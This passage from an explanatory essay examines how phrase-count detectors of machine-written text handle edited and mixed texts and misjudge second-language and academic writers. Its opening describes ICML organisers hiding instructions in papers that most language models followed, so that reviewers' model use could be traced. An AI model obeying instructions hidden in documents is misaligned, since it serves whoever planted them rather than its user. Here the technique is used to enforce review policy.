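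The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used the method on real reviewers. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers drew two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion. The risk of a false flag is higher if a review happens to contain several phrases from the list. Six phrases, for example, make 15 possible pairs, which raises the chance to about one in a billion. Across all the reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models, the organisers estimated the probability of even one false flag at 0.0001.

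They found 795 violations by 506 reviewers, about 1% of the conference's reviews. A person checked every case, partly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden instruction. The conference then rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. The organisers stress that a flag shows only that someone used a model at some point, and does not measure the quality of the review.

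The method misses many cases. Most of the models the organisers tried followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time, but not always, and the scheme was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The 795 are therefore probably the most careless users, and the true number of violations is likely higher. The method also needs a document that the suspected author will give to the model. A teacher could plant a phrase in an assignment sheet, but an editor who receives an unsolicited article has no such document.

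## What human editing does to the signal

The calculations so far have mostly treated each text as the work of either a person or a machine, but much real writing mixes the two. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the writing requests were to change text the user supplied. People also edit what chatbots write. "Machine-written" can therefore describe several kinds of text, each with a different expected frame count.

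### One paragraph, four histories

Suppose a detector's list includes "play a crucial role in", "Firstly ... Secondly", "it is important to note that", "in conclusion", "additionally" and "notably". A chatbot writes this invented paragraph, with the listed frames in italics:

> Public libraries *play a crucial role in* small towns. *Firstly*, they lend books to people who cannot afford them. *Secondly*, they offer a warm place to sit. *It is important to note that* many residents have no internet at home. *In conclusion*, closing the library would harm the whole town.

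A person who corrects it lightly might change "many residents" to "one household in eight" and leave the rest. All four frames survive. Another person restructures it, and all four vanish:

> Closing the library would harm the whole town. Many residents have no internet at home, some have nowhere else warm to sit, and plenty can't afford books.

Now suppose a person writes the first draft: "Don't shut the library. People who can't afford books borrow them there, it's a warm place to sit, and lots of us have no internet at home." A chatbot polishes it, and two frames appear:

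> The library should remain open. It lends books to people who cannot afford them and, *additionally*, offers a warm place to sit. *Notably*, many residents have no internet at home.

Finally, a chatbot supplies only a numbered outline (books, warmth, internet) and a person writes the text. The numbering leaves one frame behind:

> *Firstly*, my neighbour reads three novels a week and couldn't buy one of them. *Secondly*, the reading room is warm. Half my street has no internet, so that's where we fill in forms.

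| Version | Source of the points | Source of the wording | Listed frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine draft, lightly corrected | machine | mostly machine | 4 |
| Machine draft, restructured by a person | machine | mostly person | 0 |
| Human draft, polished by a machine | person | mostly machine | 2 |
| Human text on a machine outline | machine plan, human details | person | 1 |

The restructured draft has the fewest frames, although a machine generated all its points. The polished draft, whose ideas all came from a person, has two.

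Real polishing also seems to add different frames from those in machine drafts. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) had three models edit 1,000 human texts under many instructions. "Notably" was 27 times as common in the edited texts as in human text, "consequently" 21 times and "additionally" 6 times. But "it is important to", the start of one of early ChatGPT's best-known frames, was only 0.18 times as common. The study has about 280 edited versions of each original, so ratios for rare phrases may depend on a few originals. Still, a detector that uses a list of frames from complete machine drafts could miss polishing, or even count it as evidence of a human author.

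### What professional editors changed

The most detailed record of people editing machine prose is from 2024 and covers models that are no longer current. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) asked eight trained creative writers to mark and rewrite whatever they disliked in 200 machine-written paragraphs. The writers used about 50 labels for the faults, and the researchers merged these into seven categories. Eighteen writers then made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs, mostly fiction, by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The prompt had told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

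| Fault | Share of edits |
| --- | --- |
| Awkward word choice or phrasing | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% |
| Unnecessary exposition | 18% |
| Cliché | 17% |
| Purple prose, lack of detail, or inconsistent tense | about 17% |

About 74% of the edits replaced words with others of similar length, 18% were mainly deletions and 8% were mainly insertions. By an automatic measure, 70% of the edits other than deletions kept the meaning, although the researchers call their cutoff fuzzy.

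Some of the faults were repeated words and phrases. "Unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the machine paragraphs, and "sense of", "weight of" and "mix of" were much more common there than in the human paragraphs the tasks were based on. One writer complained about "seem to" before a verb, as in "seemed to amplify" where "amplified" would do. The researchers also looked for syntactic templates, the part-of-speech patterns that Shaib and colleagues studied. The writers edited one template 54% of the time, the one that covers "a mix of pride and", "a pang of nostalgia and" and "a flicker of hope or".

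The editors therefore left at least 46% of the template's occurrences alone, even though they were professionals paid to find faults. In the earlier example of a detector with 50 frames, most machine texts escaped detection once they lost half of their frames. Ordinary editing for quality might therefore defeat a frame count even when no one is trying to evade detection. But the template was one of the more heavily edited patterns, and short passages of fiction contain few text frames such as "in conclusion", so we can't tell from the study how often editors remove those.

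*Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from more practical writing, such as summaries and answers to questions. Experienced editors revised 2,187 machine texts, looking for repeated elements, odd openings and needless passives. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of each text. The editors changed 70% on average but usually kept the core content, and some said that rewriting a whole section often worked better than repairing it.

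Detectors of the time missed the human-edited texts but caught most of those that language models had edited. The amount of change doesn't explain the difference, because the human editors changed more of each text than GPT-4o (about 60%) and less than Llama 3.1 (about 80%). A more likely explanation is that models replace machine wording with more machine wording, while people use their own.

### Evidence in part of a text

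A paraphrasing program usually rewrites every sentence in much the same way, while a person rewrites only the sentences that seem wrong, and people disagree about which those are. When three of the writers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others made about 6. All three disliked the phrase "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but two rewrote it and one deleted it. Two of them also marked the ending of a sentence, which the third left unchanged.

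An unedited passage can keep all its frames while the average for the whole text looks human. Suppose someone rewrites 1,500 words of a 2,000-word machine essay in their own style and leaves the other 500 alone. The essay then contains an average of four frames from the earlier list of 50, compared with ten in an unedited machine essay and two in a human one. The rule that flags essays with at least eight listed frames catches only 5% of these partly rewritten essays.

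Checking each 500-word block separately, with a cutoff of four frames, catches 25% of essays if the untouched passage fills one block. The false positive rate for wholly human essays rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%, because any of an essay's four blocks can be wrongly flagged. This higher rate does not fully explain the improvement, since lowering the whole-essay cutoff to seven, with a false positive rate of 0.5%, would catch only 11%.

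The advantage shrinks if the passage doesn't match the blocks. Checking by block catches 13% when half of the passage falls in one block and half in the next, and 7% when the same 500 words are scattered evenly through the essay.

Machine-written passages often seem to be scattered among human ones. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, recorded 99 people writing in an editor that could continue or revise their text with a language model. The final texts averaged 459 words, about half of them from a model, and switched between human and model about 23 times, or roughly every 19 words. A 19-word machine passage would contain a frame from the 50-frame list only about one time in ten. Detection by passage therefore works much better on an essay with one pasted section than on one written with a chatbot sentence by sentence.

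Some mixed texts can't be divided into human and machine passages. Thai and colleagues call a mixed text heterogeneous if each part has a clear source, as in an essay with one machine-written paragraph, and homogeneous if both parties shaped every part. The polished library paragraph is homogeneous because the person supplied the point of each sentence and the chatbot supplied much of its wording. Labelling any of those sentences "human" or "machine" would be wrong, however accurate the detector.

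### Measuring the degree of machine editing

Detectors that give only a yes-or-no verdict handle polished text badly. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had five models polish 300 human texts to different degrees. After GPT-4o made "extremely minor" changes, detectors flagged between 10% and 75% of the texts, depending on the detector. GLTR flagged 7% of the untouched texts and 41% of those with extremely minor changes. Many detectors also barely distinguished light polishing from heavy. The largest RoBERTa detector, for example, flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% with major polishing.

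Those labels describe what the researchers requested, but the models may have changed more. In Artemova and colleagues' study, both models exceeded the limit in their instructions, so some of the "extremely minor" texts may have contained a fair amount of machine wording. This would make the detectors' verdicts less strange, but it wouldn't help a student who asked a chatbot only to correct commas.

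EditLens, the detector that Thai and colleagues built, instead estimates how much a machine changed a text. They had models edit human texts under many different instructions and measured how far each result had moved from the original. They then trained a language model to estimate that distance from the edited version alone. On Saha and Feizi's texts, its scores correlated at 0.80 with the amount of changed text. In a test of the writing assistant Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. When human editors had revised machine text, the score fell in 88.9% of cases.

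Several of the researchers work for the company behind Pangram, so an outside test is useful. Shan and colleagues ran a smaller version of EditLens on their edited human texts. It put 68% in the range for edited text, 5% in the range for human text and 27% in the range for fully machine-written text. That last share was 1% for grammar corrections and 35% for edits to structure. A person wrote the original draft of every text, so a teacher who treated a result in the fully machine-written range as proof of a machine draft would often be wrong.

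A single score also doesn't show where the editing happened. *MixDetect* (2026) treats the total as the product of scope (how much of the text a machine edited) and intensity (how heavily it edited those parts). In an invented example, editing 20% of a text at an intensity of 0.9 gives a total of 0.18, and so does editing 90% at an intensity of 0.2. The first text might contain one machine-written section, while the second might have been through a grammar checker. MixDetect scores each word to tell them apart. A frame count can't do this, because most words aren't part of any listed frame.

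### Does a frame count measure authorship?

If a machine polishes a person's argument, a high frame count can show at most that a machine supplied some of the wording. It isn't evidence of who found the facts or chose the argument. Those contributions usually matter more than the wording in a history essay or a lab report.

The ARB benchmark, built by Perrone and Romano, tests whether general detectors respond to the wording alone. It includes human texts that models rewrote, as well as the machine texts and rewritten machine texts already described. The detectors caught these shares at a false positive rate of 1%:

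| Detector | Machine text | Machine text, rewritten by the same model | Human text, rewritten by a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91% | 78% | 31% |
| Binoculars | 94% | 83% | 15% |
| RADAR | 67% | 65% | 12% |

A model produced the final version in all three columns, so a detector that measured only who wrote the last version should have caught similar shares of each. But the differences don't mean that the detectors recognised whose ideas they were. The rewritten human texts probably kept much of their original wording, since the models changed about 60% of the words. In machine texts, the models changed only about 35% of the words, and the rest were also machine-written. Perrone and Romano accept that their design can't separate the origin of the content from the amount of rewriting. Because models did all the rewriting, the benchmark is only indirect evidence about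 human editing.

The structure of an argument may reveal more about who planned it. In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used a program to label how each part of a text relates to the others, such as by elaborating on a point or attributing a claim to somebody. Human texts contained more attribution, and machine texts more elaboration. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions of each relation, polished human texts had an average similarity of 0.92 to the human originals, compared with 0.84 for machine texts. Machine texts edited to seem human had a similarity of 0.95 to the machine drafts and 0.86 to the human texts.

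This is more direct evidence for the earlier suggestion that a machine's plan can survive a change of frames. But individual similarities typically varied by about 0.1 around these averages, as much as the differences between the groups. Structure alone would therefore often misclassify a single text. It also can't identify the author of the ideas when a person fills a machine outline with their own observations, as in the library example.

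### Rules about wording

A defender of frame counting can reply that some rules forbid machine wording. In a language exam, for example, the examiner wants to assess the student's own wording, so machine polishing would defeat the purpose. Counting machine frames would then at least test for what the rule forbids.

Li and colleagues note that academic policies often allow polishing without disclosure but prohibit disguising machine text to evade detectors. Such a policy would allow the polished library paragraph, which contains two frames, but could prohibit the restructured machine draft, which contains none, if it was restructured to evade detection.

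Even a rule against machine wording needs a stated limit, because a ban on any machine wording would cover a single corrected comma, while a ban on mostly machine-written text would allow several machine-written paragraphs. Dycke and colleagues raised the limit from 10% to 50% machine words while keeping the texts and the detector the same. The detector's F1, a score that combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct, changed by 0.07 on their own texts and by up to 0.8 on other collections.

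Enforcing a rule that allows polishing but not drafting also requires evidence of what the writer asked for. Dycke and colleagues tested a rule under which a machine-written sentence was acceptable only if it came from a request to polish the language. The detectors, which had only the text, had F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.57. A small language model that also had the prompts scored 0.90 and 0.93 against two human judges. The comparison favours that model, because its check used 70 sentences already known to be machine-written, while the detectors had to find such sentences first. But the text alone often can't show whether a sentence broke the rule, since a chatbot could produce the same sentence by polishing a draft or writing from scratch.

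The best evidence for such a rule is therefore a record of the writing, including earlier drafts, the edit history and any prompts. But someone can retype a chatbot's answer from another screen, and the history will look like ordinary typing. A long paste may also be the writer's own notes. To keep out unrecorded machine text, Dycke and colleagues discarded any text into which a participant had pasted more than 60 characters from outside the editor, but they acknowledge that the limit was too strict.

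## People who write in the same frames

Checking drafts and edit histories takes time, so teachers usually ask for them only when an essay looks suspicious. A teacher who finds formulaic phrasing suspicious will suspect everyone who writes that way, including students who learned it in class.

In the lexical approach, second-language learners study frames such as "Firstly ...; Secondly ...; Finally ..." as units, and UBC's handout teaches research-article writers in a similar way. Learners may also know fewer alternatives, since Namkung and Römer found that frames varied less in essays at lower levels of English. According to *AI Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, an article in the trade magazine Education Today, second-language students get much of their formulaic phrasing from exam preparation.

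Academics use frames because their readers expect them. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people identify machine prose, includes the phrase "In this paper, we explore" in its abstract, which is almost identical to one of Moudraia's examples of a text frame. The researchers state that they wrote the paper themselves, although all but one used AI tools for supporting work such as copyediting. The phrase is so common that it would be unsurprising with or without that help.

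### Second-language writers

The best-known evidence of bias comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), a study from the first months of ChatGPT. The study ran seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as machine-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

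The two groups differed in age and task as well as first language, so a second experiment is more informative. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, and the share flagged fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the wording of the American essays, the share flagged rose to 57%. The detectors were responding to wording, so machine editing could make an essay less likely to be flagged as machine-written.

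Most of those detectors relied on GPT-2, and many measured how predictable the words were. None simply counted frames, although stock phrases are predictable almost by definition. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* compared 120 first-language and 120 second-language writers answering an old TOEFL question, and found no significant difference in the variety of their words. This casts doubt on the usual explanation for the bias, that second-language writers have a smaller vocabulary, though the participants were adults recruited online, who may write better than typical exam candidates. ChatGPT's vocabulary was more varied than either group's. If machine vocabulary is now richer than most people's, limited vocabulary should count as evidence of a human author.

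A much larger study, *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller problem. It tested 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students, about a quarter of whom were still learning English. Most detectors flagged the learners' essays more often, but usually by a small margin. Only four showed an effect that was both statistically significant and large by the study's standard, and two of those four did worse than guessing at separating machine essays from human ones. The most accurate detector showed almost no gap.

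Stowe and colleagues also found that seven detectors flagged non-White learners significantly more often than other students, while only one did so for White learners. Sample size may explain part of this contrast, because the study had 9,443 essays by non-White learners and 1,221 by White learners, and the same gap is easier to detect in a larger group. Three expert readers showed no significant bias but were right only about half the time.

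Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared academic manuscripts by non-native writers with the same manuscripts after a native speaker had edited them. The full collection has 135,389 pairs. The table gives the share flagged among documents from 2018 to 2022, when machine use should have been close to zero:

| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited manuscripts flagged |
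| --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |

The same editing made manuscripts look more human to MAGE and more machine-like to Fast-DetectGPT. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers, so its high rates of false flags aren't evidence of bias against non-native writers in particular. Log-rank, which measures predictability, would presumably have flagged native speakers' manuscripts too. One of the researchers works for the company that edited the manuscripts, though the results give little support to the idea that editing protects against false flags.

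Bias against second-language writers therefore depends heavily on the detector, and a good detector can largely avoid it. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about carefully developed detectors. But these results may not hold for a detector that only counts frames, because the studies tested detectors that use much more of the text.

### Academics and their conventions

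Detectors also flag abstracts from some academic fields more often than others. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts. Among those from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 24% in political science, but only 2% in chemistry. Scores were higher for abstracts with more long words and academic vocabulary, which could mean the detectors penalise scholarly style.

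The older abstracts make that explanation less likely. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, of which 152 were in theology or political science. If the conventions of those fields were enough to trigger a flag, some of these abstracts should have been flagged. Theologians may use chatbots more than chemists do, or may have picked up some of the chatbots' phrasing. The link with academic vocabulary is also hard to interpret because Karr and colleagues calculated it from originals and machine rewrites together. If rewriting adds academic words, the link would appear even if scholarly style in human abstracts had no effect on the detectors.

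A frame-based detector has fewer safeguards against this mistake. In the earlier invented example with frames A, B and C, nearly all the wrongly flagged authors had written formal essays.

### When a class has learned the frames

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which 50 are machine-written. Its detector catches 80% of machine essays and has a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 40 machine essays and about 10 human ones, so four out of five flags are correct. Now suppose the students all learned the listed frames at school, and this raises the false positive rate to 10%. The detector flags the same 40 machine essays and 95 human ones, so about seven out of ten flags are wrong.

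Nobody seems to have measured how much such teaching raises the rate, but a modest habit could do it. Take the earlier detector with 50 independent frames, each five times as common in machine text as in human text. Suppose students who learned the frames use each one three times as often as other people do, which is still well below the machine rate:

| Essay length and cutoff | Machine essays caught | Ordinary human essays flagged | Essays by students who learned the frames flagged |
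| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 words, four or more frames | 24% | 0.2% | 7% |
| 2,000 words, eight or more frames | 78% | 0.1% | 26% |

Tripling a student's use of the frames multiplies the risk of a false flag by about 37 in the short essays and by more than 200 in the long ones. Longer texts were the best remedy for the weakness of frame counts, but they make this error worse. A steady habit is easier to detect in a longer text, whether the writer is a machine or a student.

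An overall error rate can hide this. Suppose only 200 of the 1,000 students learned the frames, and 5% of the essays in each group are machine-written. The false positive rate is 10% for those 200 students and 1% for the rest.

| Students | Machine essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 who learned the frames | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| the other 800 | 32 | 8 | 81% |
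| all 1,000 | 40 | 27 | 60% |

A university that knew only the bottom row would trust a flag on one of the 200 twice as much as it should. A flag multiplies the odds of machine authorship by 80 for most students but by only 8 for these 200.

Checking several essays by each student adds to the risk of a false positive. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT and found higher false positive rates per applicant than per essay, because applicants submit more than one. If a detector counted frames, its errors would also fall repeatedly on the same people. A student who always writes "Firstly" may be flagged three times in a year, and the second and third flags will look like confirmation even though they only reflect the same habit.

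### What readers treat as signs

People who judge by reading alone look for different signs of machine writing, and these can contradict each other. Morgenstern and colleagues collected 74 surveys from high-school and undergraduate students in Vermont. Over 90% of respondents believed they could at least sometimes tell when a machine had written something. Some associated machine prose with "flowery language" and long sentences, others with plain words and short sentences. Some looked for mistakes, while others were suspicious when there were none.

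The students agreed most about neutrality, describing machine writing as unemotional and noncommittal. Morgenstern and colleagues also examined 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they suspected of containing machine text. These editors typically made the opposite complaint, objecting to promotional wording and prose that was "too enthusiastic". The researchers attribute the difference to each group noticing what was out of place, since people expect emotion from their friends but not from an encyclopedia.

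Both groups could still be right, because models write differently in different genres. A chatbot might produce a bland text message and a gushing article about a local museum. But the study didn't test whether any of the identifications were correct, so the students' confidence and the number of tags don't show how accurate either group was.

Wikipedia's guide, "Signs of AI writing", is partly a product of this tagging. Of the 797 editors who placed tags, 66 had also edited the guide, often adding examples they had come across. Other editors then cite it when they tag a page. The reasons editors gave for their tags varied less in wording when they cited the guide. The guide warns that its signs aren't conclusive, but people can easily leave out that warning when they use the list elsewhere. Humanizer, the plug-in built on the list, had more than 63,400 stars (users' bookmarks) on the software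 site GitHub by November 2026.

Editors gave a reason for 6,046 of the tags. In December 2025, roughly 80% of the reasons mentioned a feature of the text, but by September 2026 fewer than 20% did. Over the same period, the share citing an outside source rose above 80%. The source was usually the guide at first, but from July it was mostly a noticeboard where editors coordinate the clean-up of machine text. Many reasons were only a link to the noticeboard.

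The shift towards bare links could mean that editors stopped examining the prose, or only that they moved their explanations to another page. Three editors placed 70% of the tags, so their habits strongly affect the totals. When the researchers excluded those editors' tags, the shift still occurred, but later. Either way, a writer who sees only a link can't tell from the tag which phrases prompted it.

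### Accusations about style

In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) mention an autistic student whose professor accused her of using AI. She described her own writing as "formulaic" and thought this might make it resemble a machine's. Chambers and Kelley call the accusation false but don't give the professor's reasons or say how the case ended. A professor in that position could fairly point out that chatbots write formulaically too. Disputes like this are hard to settle because the phrasing fits both accounts, so only other evidence, such as drafts, could decide between them.

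They also mention a professor who faced the same accusation over emails and attributed it to being autistic. To see whether such cases form a pattern, they ran an old GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. The difference was statistically significant but small, and forum membership is only a rough guide to who is autistic. The posts from the autism forums were no more predictable than the others, so the result doesn't support the idea that formulaic wording caused the higher rate.

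Accusations seem to be common. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork, with twice as many reports from Black teenagers as from White or Latino ones. The 10% figure may be too high, because teenagers who did use AI have a reason to call an accusation false. The survey also doesn't show how many cases involved phrasing. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that many students worry about false flags before anyone has accused them. One student described having to explain AI detectors to several teachers and school board members in a video meeting.

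Accusing someone of using AI can also be a way to end an argument. Morgenstern and colleagues showed their students an exchange in which one person answers a moderate opinion with "this feels very chatgpt". Some students pointed to dashes and sentence structure, but others thought the person replying just wanted to dismiss the opinion.

### Adopting and avoiding machine phrasing

The human rate of a marker can change in either direction once people have read enough machine prose. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for such changes in 824,634 largely unscripted podcast episodes in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), the study mentioned earlier, which has since been updated with data up to April 2026. They compared the use of each word with that of a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT.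 In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its expected level between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When participants later described new pictures on their own, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The test came minutes after the game and involved single words, so it is weak evidence about whether people absorb whole frames, or for how long.

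*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in machine-associated words in unscripted speech but left the cause open, since models may favour words that were already becoming popular. The podcast study is better evidence that models caused the change, because the rise it found began around the time of ChatGPT's release and the same method found no such change at earlier dates.

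Use of "delve" then fell, and by early 2026 it was 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample across all subjects. Newer models use the word less, but that alone should only have returned speakers to their old habits. In general, words that ChatGPT avoids didn't become rarer in speech. Deliberate avoidance is therefore a likely explanation, although the 35% figure has a wide margin of error, from 7% to 57%.

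People seem to avoid only notorious words. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited machine drafts to match their own style but didn't often remove words associated with AI. Tabach warned about half of 21 writers that a detector would scan their work, and found no measurable difference between their texts and the others'. All the writers had a chatbot, and most of what they submitted matched its answers word for word. Judges still picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time. That result is less certain than it looks, because the test treated the 1,999 judgements as independent even though they covered only 41 texts. The warned writers also faced no penalty, so students with a degree at stake might try harder to avoid detection.

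People therefore seem to pick up machine phrasing without noticing, and avoid only the phrases they have heard are signs of it. Comparing a text with human writing from before ChatGPT overstates how strongly the words people have picked up suggest a machine wrote it, and understates this for the words they now avoid.

The em dash can be a misleading sign of machine-written prose even though its use has increased. According to *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), the share of medical preprints with an em dash in the discussion section roughly tripled after chatbots arrived, to almost one in five in 2025. But if the old rate had continued, about a third of the 2025 papers with a dash would have had one anyway.

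Honest writers also spend effort avoiding these frames. Morgenstern and colleagues describe becoming "hyper-aware" of every em dash and every list of three in their own paper. A student who doesn't use a chatbot can lose time replacing perfectly good frames, a task that a chatbot user can leave to a program.

### A count as a reason to ask

Frame counts are much easier to justify when a high count leads only to a question for the student. In the class that learned the frames, the detector flags 135 essays, of which 40 are machine-written. A teacher who picked 135 essays at random would find about seven machine-written ones. The teacher can also show the student which phrases led to the question, which is impossible with a bare score from a learned detector. Karr and colleagues recommend much the same approach for commercial detectors, where any flag would lead to a review of drafts, declared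 AI use and the author's explanation. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* adds keystroke logs as possible evidence and argues that institutions, not individual teachers, should set the rules.

The 135 conversations would take about 34 hours at 15 minutes each, and 95 of the students would have done nothing wrong. The inquiry will also make some mistakes. Suppose that 10% of honest students can't produce drafts or explain their essay convincingly, and that 70% of those who used a machine can't either. The inquiry would then find against about 10 honest students and 28 others, so about a quarter of its findings would be wrong. If the first test had kept its original false positive rate of 1%, only about 3% would be wrong. A follow-up reduces the harm from a poor first test but doesn't remove it. Second-language students may also find it harder to defend their work in an interview.

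The flags also become less accurate as machine users learn which frames to avoid. If half of the 40 flagged machine users varied their frames and escaped detection, the teacher would question the other 20 and the same 95 honest students. Only 17% of the flags would be correct.

A teacher can reduce these harms by comparing an essay with the student's supervised writing. If "Firstly" and "in conclusion" appear there too, they are no reason to question the student. Without such writing, classmates who had the same lessons are a better comparison than students in general. Ignoring the frames that the course teaches would also protect honest students, but it would leave fewer frames to count. Teachers could also require drafts from everyone, which means more work for students and staff but doesn't single anyone out for their style.
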